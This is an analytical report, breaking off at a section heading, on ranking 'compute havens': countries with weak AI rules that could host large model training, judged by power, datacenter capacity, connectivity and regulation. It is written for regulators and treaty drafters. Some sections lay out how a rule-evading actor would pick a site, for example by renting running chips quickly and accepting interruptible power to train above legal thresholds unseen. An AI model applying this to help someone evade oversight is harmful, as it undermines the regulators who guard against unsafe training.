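# Ranking candidate compute havens by power price, datacenter capacity, connectivity and regulation

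## What a compute haven is and who needs a ranking

Developers train and run large AI models in datacenters, which are buildings that hold thousands of specialised processors and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. "Compute" is the field's term for the processing power in these buildings. Each datacenter is subject first to the law of the state where it stands. Governments have begun to write rules for the most capable models, and these rules differ between countries, so where a developer puts its compute can determine which rules it has to follow.

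A compute haven is a jurisdiction that can host large AI workloads and has weak, unenforced or absent AI rules. Iceland and Norway have cheap power, but European rules apply there, so they are good sites for industry rather than havens. Many other states have no AI law but also have no spare electricity, no large datacenter and limited connections to the rest of the internet. Nobody could train a large model there, so the missing law matters little for now. A candidate is a possible haven that is still being assessed.

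A country can be a compute haven whether its government keeps rules light to attract developers or has not yet addressed the subject. Malaysia in mid-2025 was closer to the second case. According to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025), the country had drawn more than $43 billion of datacenter-related investment since 2021, but its strategic trade law did not list servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods. Local operators could in principle rent computing to almost any client, including Chinese firms that US export controls barred from buying the chips.

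### Power, chips and FLOP

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use equal to one million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. Large buyers pay by the MWh, and $10 per MWh equals one cent per kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI datacenters, compares the demand of the smallest sites it tracks, under 50 MW, with that of a small city such as Albany, New York, and the demand of the largest, over 1,000 MW, with that of San Diego. These figures cover only IT power, which is the power the computing equipment uses. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%.

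AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly Nvidia GPUs, on which developers train and run large models. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second. Lawmakers usually measure a model's size by the total FLOP used to train it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

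Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. Inference favours sites near customers because it involves constant traffic between them and the datacenter. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) points out that training does not involve this traffic, and concludes that leading companies might one day train models in countries of the global South, where land is cheap and governments are eager for investment.

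The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s on 1,246 MW of IT power, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. A 100 MW site with equally efficient chips would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents and could in theory perform 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of the theoretical speed, and at that rate the site would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. With 30% added for overhead, it would use about 94,000 MWh in that time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) assumes a US price of $75 per MWh, which would make the electricity bill about $7 million. It also estimates that a 100 MW site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. Because the electricity bill is so small compared with that revenue, a low power price is a weak reason to build on the other side of the world.

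### Where the worry comes from

The warning about relocation appears in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues that firms renting out compute should act as intermediaries for AI regulators. Such a firm already knows from its billing records how many chips each customer used and for how long. It could keep those records for the state, check who its customers are and what kinds of jobs they run, and cut off any who break the rules.

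All of this depends on the firm being within the regulator's reach. Heim and colleagues warned that if one country acts alone, providers and customers may move to places with looser rules, and the country would then lose both the business and its view of the activity it wanted to monitor. Malicious actors and people running high-risk projects would have the same incentive to move. Some states might deliberately keep their standards low to attract investment, much as Ireland used low corporate tax. Heim and colleagues had no measurements of how many firms would leave. They listed the elasticity of the compute market, meaning how readily customers change location when rules change, among the questions that need further study.

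Nussbaum (2023) had raised a similar worry, starting from financial crime, in *Offshore*, an essay for the national-security site Lawfare. Nussbaum imagined a firm that wants to sway a neighbouring country's election with machine-written misinformation, which the law at home may forbid. A Bermuda holding company licenses the model from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a datacenter in Brazil and passes the profits to Guernsey, so no single regulator sees the whole arrangement.

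People still make this argument. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala likened developers to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage", the choice of a location for its lighter rules, will send AI development to places with minimal oversight, and treats the warning as part of a wider case against safety rules. A company that would have to comply has a reason to overstate how easily it could leave. A regulator can only test such a threat by finding out what the other locations offer.

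### How far the tax-haven comparison goes

A tax haven lets a company or a rich individual book money under a more lenient law than the one at home. A compute haven is similar up to a point, in that the home state loses control of something it meant to regulate and a small state can profit from the loss. Nussbaum also drew a comparison with shipping. Owners register a large share of the world's big ships in Panama, Liberia and a few other small countries, whose "flags of convenience" spare them stricter rules on safety and working conditions. Nussbaum reasoned that if owners can do this with ships, which are massive and easy to track, AI systems should be even harder to pin down.

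A compute haven has to hold the machines, whereas a ship registered in Panama never has to go there and a company in Guernsey can exist only on paper. Money crosses a border in seconds, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a datacenter takes 22 months from project approval to the first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Those figures leave out early planning and the further year or so a large site needs to reach full capacity. The grid connection is the biggest problem for most operators. In North America, the average wait for a large transformer alone is now more than two years.

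A haven also cannot offer much of a discount. IT equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a current AI datacenter, according to Bank of America figures cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and it costs much the same everywhere. They estimate that a one-year delay costs roughly $550 million for a 100 MW site in the United States. On that estimate, a developer who builds abroad purely to escape regulation, and opens a year later as a result, is worse off unless the rules at home would have cost more than that.

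The comparison holds better once a datacenter exists. A customer can rent chips in another country over a network connection, and Heim and colleagues thought the wide spread of existing datacenters might make the market fairly easy to rearrange. A workload can move much faster than a datacenter, so for anyone concerned with the coming year, chips already running in a lax jurisdiction matter far more than a minister's announcement of a gigawatt campus. A developer can also split a training run among several sites, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as increasingly feasible, so a haven needs to host only part of the run.

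### The case that havens matter little

Many researchers regard compute as the easiest part of AI to govern, and their reasons are also arguments against the idea of a haven. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) observes that large-scale training needs a building with thousands of chips and heavy power use, which is hard to hide. Whoever holds the chips can deny others access to them, and inspectors can count them, unlike ideas or talent. The supply chain is also very narrow, since one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

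Later counts support this view. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI datacenters, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, using little more than satellite images, permits and company announcements. It also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even Nussbaum conceded that the best systems tend to belong to large firms with much to lose from irresponsible behaviour. On this view, a regulator can address most of the problem by dealing with a few companies, wherever their datacenters are.

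Some statistical evidence suggests that strict limits on sending personal data abroad don't push datacenters into nearby countries. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, followed datacenter openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024, when 71 of those countries adopted limits at least as strict as the European Union's. Openings in nearby countries stayed flat after each change, and domestic openings rose by about a third in countries with more consumer-facing industry.

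This is good evidence against a general flight from regulation, but only indirect evidence about AI rules. Limits on data transfers draw datacenters into a country because firms have to process data there, whereas a safety requirement on training would drive datacenters out, if it moved them at all. The test for displacement also covered only each country's own region. Kässi and Lehdonvirta thought longer moves unlikely because datacenters have to be near their users, but this mostly doesn't apply to training.

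The argument from visibility also has a gap, because seeing a site does not give a foreign regulator any power over it. Visibility is incomplete too. Epoch AI's tracker covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, according to the group's *AI data centers* page.

The argument from size is harder to answer. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW of electricity, including overhead. A haven with a single 100 MW site would account for less than 0.5% of that, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 MW as large but no longer the scale of frontier training. Yet by the arithmetic above, such a site could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The plausible danger is a model large enough to meet legal thresholds, trained out of sight of any regulator and some way behind the leading models. That is a much smaller problem than an exodus of AI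 companies, but it still merits regulators' attention.

### Who would use a ranking

A domestic regulator wants to know how strict it can be without driving developers abroad. If no lax jurisdiction has chips to rent, a developer's threat to leave has little credibility, and the regulator can set stricter terms. If two or three do, the regulator can approach those governments first about sharing information, or press its own cloud companies to check customers in their foreign datacenters as they would at home. A ranking for regulators should give more weight to operating capacity, the datacenter power already in use, than to capacity that is under construction or announced.

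An export-control office decides which shipments of AI chips to license. It needs to anticipate, a few years ahead, where a buyer would have enough power and datacenter space to use a large order, and who might rent the chips afterwards. In the Malaysian case, the risk came from renting out the chips after a lawful sale. The office could use the ranking to focus its limited staff on high-ranked places, where it would have grounds to attach conditions to licences or send inspectors.

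Treaty drafters have the longest horizon and need to know which states' absence would undermine the agreement. Heim and colleagues suggested a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and a "club" whose members would give access to advanced chips only to states that adopt its oversight rules. They admitted that such a club could hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners lead in chipmaking. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure to form such clubs but also expects divergent national interests to strain them. A ranking would help drafters choose which states to bring in before the treaty takes effect and judge what each might want in return. They could rank a country with a large hydropower surplus and no datacenters near the top, even if a regulator would place it near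 the bottom.

### The four criteria

The definition leads to four criteria. Power covers the price per MWh, the surplus a country has beyond its own demand, and the time a new site would wait for a grid connection. Datacenter capacity covers the megawatts in operation and the AI chips they power. Connectivity is the quality of the network links that carry data in and out. Regulation covers what the local AI rules require, whether anyone enforces them, and how far another state's law applies to the site through its chips, its operator or the market for its models.

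The ranking uses power, capacity and connectivity to judge whether a place can host large workloads, and regulation to judge whether anyone would watch or stop them. Strength in one does not obviously make up for failure in another, so how to combine them is a separate problem. The sensible order is to settle each measure separately, starting with power because a country without it can host nothing, then apply them all to real candidates (Iceland and Norway, Paraguay, Central Asia, the Gulf states, Ethiopia, Bhutan and Laos) and combine the results last.

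## Measuring cheap power: price, surplus and time to connection

Most published comparisons of power across countries give only the price. Price is easier to look up than the surplus or the wait for a connection, but it usually matters least of the three for an AI datacenter. Comparisons here assume a site that draws 100 MW, including cooling. At full load for all 8,760 hours of the year, it uses 876,000 MWh.

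### Choosing the right price

A single region can have several electricity prices that differ by a factor of three. In the European Union, households paid an average of €290 per MWh in the second half of 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Stark gaps in EU household energy costs as taxes take bigger slice*. Mid-sized businesses paid €184. Energy-intensive industries, such as aluminium smelting, paid about $115 in 2024, and the wholesale price averaged about $95 in 2025. Comparing one candidate's household price with another's wholesale price would make the ranking meaningless.

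Household prices are the easiest to find but the least useful. Taxes and levies made up 29% of the EU household price, and households also pay for low-voltage wires that a datacenter doesn't use. In poorer countries, household prices can understate what a datacenter would pay, because a government may subsidise household electricity without offering the same rate to a foreign company.

Business tariffs are closer, but the headline figures usually describe small customers. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus businesses pay second highest electricity rates in Europe* (2026) gives prices from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that range from €75 per MWh in Finland to €255 in Ireland. These prices apply to businesses that use 500 to 2,000 MWh a year, but a 100 MW site uses more than 400 times the upper limit. Eurostat's top band starts at 150,000 MWh, and prices there can move in the opposite direction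 from those for small businesses. *Electricity and natural gas prices for household and final non-household customers*, from Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute, shows that in the first half of 2025 prices for the smallest Bulgarian businesses rose 6.9% from the previous half-year, while prices in the top band fell 17.5%.

The most comparable international figures are the International Energy Agency's (IEA) estimates of final electricity prices for energy-intensive industries. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the IEA's 2024 averages as $47 per MWh in Norway, $63 in the United States and India, $77 in China and $115 in the EU. The gaps hardly changed in 2025, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*. The main weakness of these figures is coverage, because Norway is the only candidate in this ranking that belongs to the IEA. Dawn had to find Pakistan's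 price elsewhere because the country is not a member.

Generators and large buyers set spot prices hour by hour on a wholesale market. These prices are public and up to date, but they leave out grid charges and taxes and can change quickly. After the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz cut off nearly a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, average spot prices in the EU and Japan in the second quarter of 2026 were more than 30% higher than a year earlier, while US prices barely moved, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). Prices in some markets are now often negative, as they were in Spain for 17% of hours in the first half of 2026. A datacenter that runs around the clock gets little extra benefit from those hours, because it also buys power during the expensive evenings and pays roughly the average price.

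Large datacenters normally buy power under negotiated contracts, few of which are public. One public contract, from Paraguay, sets a price of $48.91 per MWh. Australia's average spot price in the first half of 2026 was almost the same, $49, according to Climate Control News' *Local energy prices plummet*, but an Australian buyer would also have to pay for delivery. For any contract price, the analyst should find out how long it lasts, whether the buyer must pay for power it doesn't use, who pays for the substation, and whether the price depends on a subsidy that a later government could withdraw. Indexation, the clause that raises the price each year, matters as much as the starting price. At 3% a year, $48.91 becomes almost $70 after twelve years.

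For each candidate, the analyst should record one delivered price for a customer using more than 150,000 MWh a year. The best source is a published contract, followed by the tariff for the largest industrial users. If neither is available, the analyst can add grid charges and taxes to the average spot price. ACER's *EU Electricity network tariff repository* (2026), which the EU's energy regulators maintain, lists grid charges for EU countries. The spreadsheet should show beside each price whether it comes from a contract, a tariff or a spot-price estimate, so that readers can see which comparisons are weak.

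### Testing the surplus

A low price often indicates spare electricity, but it can also result from a subsidy, so the surplus needs a separate test. The simplest test is to subtract annual demand, including power line losses, from annual generation. A 100 MW site needs about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh, or a million MWh) a year. A country with an annual deficit, such as Kazakhstan, fails this test unless someone builds a new power plant for the site.

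Passing the annual test proves little, because power plants have to generate electricity at the moment customers use it. The better measure takes the worst hour of the worst season:

surplus power = available generation − peak demand − reserve − committed exports

Suppose a country generates 32 TWh a year, nearly all of it from dams, and uses 24 TWh. The remaining 8 TWh would supply nine 100 MW sites around the clock. At the end of the dry season, though, low reservoirs limit the dams to 4,600 MW. Demand on the hottest evenings reaches 4,000 MW, and the grid operator holds back 400 MW in case a generator fails. With no export commitments, that leaves 200 MW, enough for two sites.

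The analyst then has to repeat the calculation for about five years ahead, since a datacenter approved today will operate mostly under later conditions. The IEA expects world electricity demand to grow by 3.8% in 2027. At that rate the invented country's peak demand would reach 4,820 MW in five years, leaving it 620 MW short. National growth rates vary widely (the IEA forecasts 7% for India in 2026 and 2% for the EU), so the analyst should use the country's own. The calculation should include new power plants that are under construction, but not plants the government has only announced or surplus power that another datacenter has already reserved.

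The generation figure for a country that depends on dams should come from a dry year. El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, typically reduces hydropower in Latin America and Southeast Asia, and the IEA warned in mid-2026 that a strong one could do so this year. Countries that burn imported fuel are exposed to supply interruptions, so their idle gas plants count as surplus only if they can get gas. Bangladesh and Pakistan had to restrict electricity use when the Hormuz crisis interrupted gas supplies.

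The electricity also has to reach the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention a South Korean transmission line from the east coast to the capital region that was due in 2019 and is running eight years late. A datacenter near the capital can't use surplus power stuck behind such a bottleneck, although a developer may be able to build next to the power plants instead.

Small grids also need to be checked for whether they can absorb rapid swings in demand. The processors in an AI datacenter work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) describes swings of about half a site's rated capacity in less than a second. A large grid can absorb the resulting 50 MW swing from a 100 MW site, but it could disturb voltage on a grid with a peak of a few hundred megawatts. Batteries can smooth the swings, at extra cost.

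The last part of the test is whether the power is firm, meaning that the supplier has to deliver it around the clock. Suppliers often offer a discount or a faster connection to customers who accept interruptions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that the United States and the EU could accommodate some 110 GW of new datacenters if these reduced their grid demand just 1% of the time. But interruptions are expensive for a site with paying customers. A site with revenue of nearly $200 million a month would lose close to $24 million a year if it had no backup power and lost 1% of its hours. A 100 MW site would save about the same amount each year by paying Paraguay's $48.91 instead of the US price of $75.

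### Estimating time to power

Time to power is the number of months from project approval to the first running chips. In many countries, the wait for a grid connection alone can be five to ten years, according to the IEA. Gas turbines can take around five years to arrive, about twice as long as transformers. A developer can pursue several of these steps at once, so the analyst should look for the slowest one rather than add up all the waits.

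Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a method that is reasonable to copy. They looked for comparable datacenters in each country, measured the time from announcement (or the start of construction) to first operation, and adjusted the result for what they knew about the local grid. In the United States, they had dates for 20 large projects from Epoch AI. Projects that generated electricity on site took an average of 13 months, and those that relied on the grid took 25. Because connection queues have lengthened since then, and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects, they raised the estimates to 18 and 30 months, which average to their US figure of 24.

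Other countries had much less data. The estimate for India's grid, 39 months, relies heavily on two datacenters built by one company, Colt. The estimate for the United Arab Emirates, the fastest country, depends largely on one campus that is still under construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rate their confidence as moderate to high for the United States and moderate to low everywhere else. An analyst studying Laos or Ethiopia will have even fewer projects to draw on, and should give a range of perhaps a year or more on either side of the estimate.

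Measured lead time also depends on when counting starts. The first phase of OpenAI's datacenter in Abilene, Texas, was running after 13 months, while Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to operating a 100 MW site there. Part of that gap is a real difference in speed, but part of it is land purchase and planning, which most estimates leave out. A ranking should use the same start and end points for every candidate.

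A long queue for connections is weaker evidence of delay than it seems. Requests from large users in Texas grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA, yet the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Many of those projects will never be built. The queue may matter even less in a country where the government owns the utility, since officials can tell the utility whom to connect first, as they do in the UAE.

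A developer can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this can save a year or more. The IEA is less convinced that it is faster for datacenters at scale, because turbines are scarce and a site has to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs for reliable power. These views are compatible for a 100 MW site, which can use smaller turbines or engines that are still available sooner. For a candidate without a gas supply, the analyst should use the grid estimate alone, which in the US case would mean 30 months instead of 24.

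### Carnegie's model of ten countries

To see how much each of these factors matters, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and published the results in June 2026. The model estimates the lifetime value of the same 100 MW datacenter in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lifetime value is all future income minus all costs, with later years counting for less.

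The imaginary owner is a large technology company that pays for the site out of its own profits and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. It rents out each chip for $10 an hour at first, and for less as newer chips appear. The chips are busy 70% of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years. The site reaches full capacity a year after it starts operating and runs for twelve years, after which the model values it at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The model discounts future income by about 6% a year, after inflation. Each country's result is the average of two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which it burns gas on site until the connection is ready.

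The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5% above that of the United States, which is second. Finland and Canada follow, then India. Australia, France, South Korea and the United Kingdom fall between India and Germany, which is last. The order mostly follows time to power, which is 34 months in the United Kingdom and 40 in South Korea. The baseline leaves out the Iran war, which would count against the UAE.

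Changes of a year or less in opening dates reorder the ranking. The United States would rank first if its projects opened nine months sooner and fifth if they opened a year later. India would rise from fifth to second if it could build a year faster. In the model, a US site is worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime, and the table shows how much of that the owner would lose from various changes.

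| Change at a US site | Loss in lifetime value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 |
| Opening 12 months late | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Opening 6 months late | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by 50% | 221 |
| Opening 3 months late | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| On-site gas turbines double in price | 168 |
| Electricity price rises by 25% | 110 |
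| Upfront tax deduction for equipment ends | 61 |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | 60 |
| Modest tariffs on servers | 43 |
| Natural gas doubles in price | 20 |

The two rows on turbines and natural gas apply only to the case with on-site generation.

### Why the chips matter more than the electricity

Electricity prices have little effect on the cost of compute because the chips are expensive. At the end of 2025, the Abilene site ran about 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW, or roughly 2 kW per chip. At $75 per MWh, electricity for a chip that rents for $10 an hour costs about 15 cents an hour. At Paraguay's price, it would cost 10 cents.

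Costs show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that a large US datacenter costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, with the cost of equipment and buildings spread over their useful lives. It assumes an electricity price of $83.40 per MWh, 14% overhead for cooling and other uses, and 71% average use of capacity. At those values, electricity costs about $590,000 per megawatt a year, so free electricity would cut the total by only 7%. The lifespan of the IT equipment matters far more. The annual cost is about $13 million per megawatt if the owner replaces the equipment after three years and $7 million if it lasts seven.

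Estimates of the IT share of capital cost vary, and Bank of America's 80% is at the high end. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use about 70% in their own model, and the consulting firm McKinsey estimates 66%, perhaps because it included datacenters that do not run AI. The conclusion holds for all three estimates, since IT equipment makes up most of the spending in each.

### Setting price against delay

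A 100 MW site that pays the Paraguayan price of $48.91 per MWh instead of $75 saves $26.09 on each of the 876,000 MWh it uses in a year, or about $23 million. A one-year delay costs $543 million, so the owner would need almost 24 years of savings to make up for it.

That comparison somewhat understates the value of cheap power, because it sets one year's saving against a loss over the whole life of the site. In the model's table, losses rise linearly with electricity prices, by about $59 million for every $10 per MWh. A cut of $26.09 per MWh should therefore be worth about $153 million over the site's lifetime, which is still less than the $178 million the owner would lose by opening three months late.

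In the ranking, a price difference of $10 per MWh is therefore worth about one month of delay. Norway's industrial price was $68 per MWh below the EU average in 2024, which would make up for a delay of seven to nine months. A site in Germany takes 18 months longer to connect than one in the United States, so its electricity would need to be about $150 per MWh cheaper to compensate. On most measures, German industry pays less than $150 per MWh, so no discount could make up for the delay.

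The rule depends on the model's assumptions, especially the discount rate. At a 6% discount rate, delaying every payment by a year reduces the total value by 5.7%. The model's loss from a one-year delay is about 5.5%, so nearly all of it comes from discounting. A small company borrowing at 12% would lose almost 11%, and a government using a 2% discount rate would lose about 2%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that late developers fall behind competitors and lose customers to them, which discounting does not measure.

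They also assume that a chip earns the same rent everywhere. When they checked cloud prices, most of the ten countries were within a 10% band, with South Korea 23% higher. Differences within that band matter, because a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to the lifetime value. If a fall has a similar effect, a site whose customers demanded a 5% discount, perhaps because they distrusted the local courts or the network connection, would lose about $850 million, more than it would lose from a year's delay. This is a serious problem when applying the model to most compute havens, because nobody has yet tested what customers would pay there.

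Several smaller simplifications affect the exact figures. The model counts money by calendar year, so a short delay can push a large chip purchase into the next year and make the loss look smaller. This is why a one-year delay costs much less than twice what a six-month delay does. The baseline also ignores a tax holiday that India has announced for foreign-owned AI datacenters, which could lift India above the United States. Most of the data is public, while companies keep their real costs and contracts private. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the trends are more reliable than any single number, which seems right, since delay would still outweigh price if the figures were off by a third.

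### When the aim is to avoid rules

The model describes an owner who wants to earn as much as possible. That includes a company that treats safety rules as another expense, and the table applies to it with little change.

It fits much less well for an actor that cannot do what it wants at home at any price, such as a firm that export controls bar from buying advanced chips, or a group planning a training run that its own government would forbid. Such an actor has no domestic site to compare with, so Texas's speed is irrelevant. If it also has no customers, it loses no rent while it waits, and most of the $543 million does not apply.

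Speed still matters to this kind of actor for other reasons. The model it wants to train becomes less valuable as other developers move ahead. Construction is also hard to hide, so a site that takes two years to build gives regulators two years to react. Both are reasons to look for chips that are already running. The relevant wait is then the number of weeks until it can rent them, and the wait for a new grid connection may not matter.

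Firm power matters less because developers regularly save the state of a training run and can resume it after an interruption. If a supplier cut the power 10% of the time, a one-month run would take a little over three days longer, plus some time to restart. A commercial operator might reject such a contract, but an analyst who excludes every country that offers only interruptible power could overlook a workable site. The required surplus is also smaller, because 100 MW is enough to train a model above the usual legal threshold, even if a large company would want ten times as much.

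The price of electricity remains a minor factor in most cases, because electricity is still about 7% of the cost and someone has to pay for the chips whether or not they bring in revenue. The main exception is an actor that has to use older chips. These are cheaper to buy but do less computation per unit of electricity, so power is a larger share of the total cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also point out that power costs matter more when a datacenter earns less. Electricity at $75 per MWh takes 7.5% of revenue for a chip that rents for $1 an hour and draws 1 kilowatt, compared with 1.5% for a GB200.

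These adjustments are inferences, since there is little evidence on how such actors choose a location. The ranking should score power twice. For commercial developers, the score should combine price and time to power, counting each month of waiting as $10 per MWh, and require a firm surplus that lasts at least five years. For actors trying to avoid rules, it should depend on whether the country can supply 100 MW for most hours of the coming year and how soon someone could be using chips there, with price only as a tie-breaker. A country with expensive, unreliable electricity and a half-empty datacenter would score badly for commercial developers but could still rank near the top for actors trying to avoid rules.

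## Counting datacenters, AI chips and network links

An actor trying to avoid rules may care most about chips it can rent this month, so the analyst has to find out how much capacity each candidate already has. Published totals are a poor guide because many add planned campuses to running ones, or count every datacenter in a country when only a few contain AI chips.

### Running sites and planned ones

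For each candidate, the analyst should keep separate totals for operating capacity, capacity under construction and announced capacity. A site counts as under construction only if there is visible work, such as cleared land or finished roofs. Otherwise it counts as announced, even if a minister has signed an agreement.

Two rankings from 2025 credit individual countries with more computing capacity than the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the whole world. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), by the hosting company TRG Datacenters, adds up 746 entries from a list of GPU clusters that Epoch AI used to maintain, and credits the United States with 39.7 million. A chart on the data site Voronoi (2025) gives almost the same US figure and puts the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million.

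The excess seems to come from unbuilt campuses. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* lists a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100-equivalents, and notes that the figure is a very rough estimate. A separate entry gives 2.5 million for one part of the same campus, so adding up the column counts that part twice. The two entries total 22.5 million, which is nearly all of Voronoi's figure for the country. Epoch AI had marked both as planned, so filtering by status would have removed them.

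Epoch AI's current database of datacenters has a stricter rule, including a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely. Even these sites can be delayed, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of a Wisconsin datacenter in January 2025. Sites in the database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). A site that breaks ground in December 2026 could therefore open as early as the start of 2028 or as late as mid-2030. Announced capacity should earn no points in a regulator's ranking, though treaty drafters can note it as a sign of what a government wants.

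The megawatts also need a common definition. The 100 MW promised in a press release may be IT power or the power of the whole facility. To convert between them, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. A 100 MW facility would then have 83 MW for computing if one of those companies ran it, and 71 MW otherwise. Electricity bills are a weak check on either figure, because AI datacenters typically draw only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

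### Finding the AI chips

Stanford HAI counts 5,427 datacenters of all kinds in the United States, while Epoch AI tracks 99 AI datacenters worldwide. Most datacenters run websites, company databases and phone networks on ordinary processors. A national directory that lists a dozen datacenters may therefore include none that could train a large model.

Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite images that together distinguish an AI datacenter from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. It then estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

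IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Most estimates are less precise, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

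The last step, converting power into a chip count, will be the weakest for most candidates. Unless a company has disclosed its hardware, Epoch AI infers the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought. This method works for Google or Microsoft but is much less reliable for a state telecoms company or a private firm in Central Asia, which could have filled the same building with chips several years old.

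Suppose a government advertises a 1,000 MW "AI hub". Images show a 40 MW building under construction and a finished 5 MW hall, whose operator rents out GPUs. Another 15 MW of ordinary datacenters serves banks and phone companies. The operating AI capacity is 5 MW, or about 3.6 MW of IT power. Assuming chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the hall would hold about 4,200 H100-equivalents and need more than two years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The 40 MW building could reach that total in a little over three months once it opened, so the analyst should watch that building rather than the advertised 1,000 MW.

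A host government may not have the records an analyst needs. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said officials were struggling to enforce new chip rules because they lacked proper records of who the customers were, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The government had to ask Washington for the names. Analysts have a much better starting point in states that require datacenter operators to register, as Norway does.

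### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Another way to count is by what customers can rent. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a census of six large cloud providers in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. These companies divide their services into "cloud regions", groups of connected datacenters named after a nearby city, and customers choose the region where a job will run. The researchers used the providers' websites and customer menus to record which regions offered any of five Nvidia chips. They also interviewed ten people from cloud companies, research and policy.

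They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips, and China and the United States had 49 of the 101. The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

| Group | Best chip on offer | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training | 17, including the United States and China |
| Compute South | V100 (2017), better suited to inference | 13 |
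| Compute Desert | None | All others |

The purpose was to see which states could govern AI through the datacenters in their territory. A Compute North country could, for example, require an audit before a developer trains a model there.

The census is of little use for this ranking because it puts nearly every candidate in the same group. Saudi Arabia was in the Compute South. Norway, Qatar and the UAE had cloud regions but none with the listed chips, so they were in the Compute Desert along with Iceland, Paraguay, Ethiopia, Bhutan, Laos and all of Central Asia. The census does show how few countries had rentable training chips three years ago.

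The method also leaves out a lot of hardware. The researchers could record which chips a region offered but not how many, because cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential. They excluded Google's own TPU chips, private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland, for example, had no cloud region with the listed chips, yet it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

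A follow-up study, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty" in Chinese), extended the method to nine companies with about 70% of the world cloud market. The 30% it leaves out probably matters more in a haven than elsewhere, because a customer that Amazon or Microsoft would turn away has to rent from a smaller company. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites an Oxford analysis that found datacenters for advanced AI in only 32 countries.

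### Country shares and what they leave out

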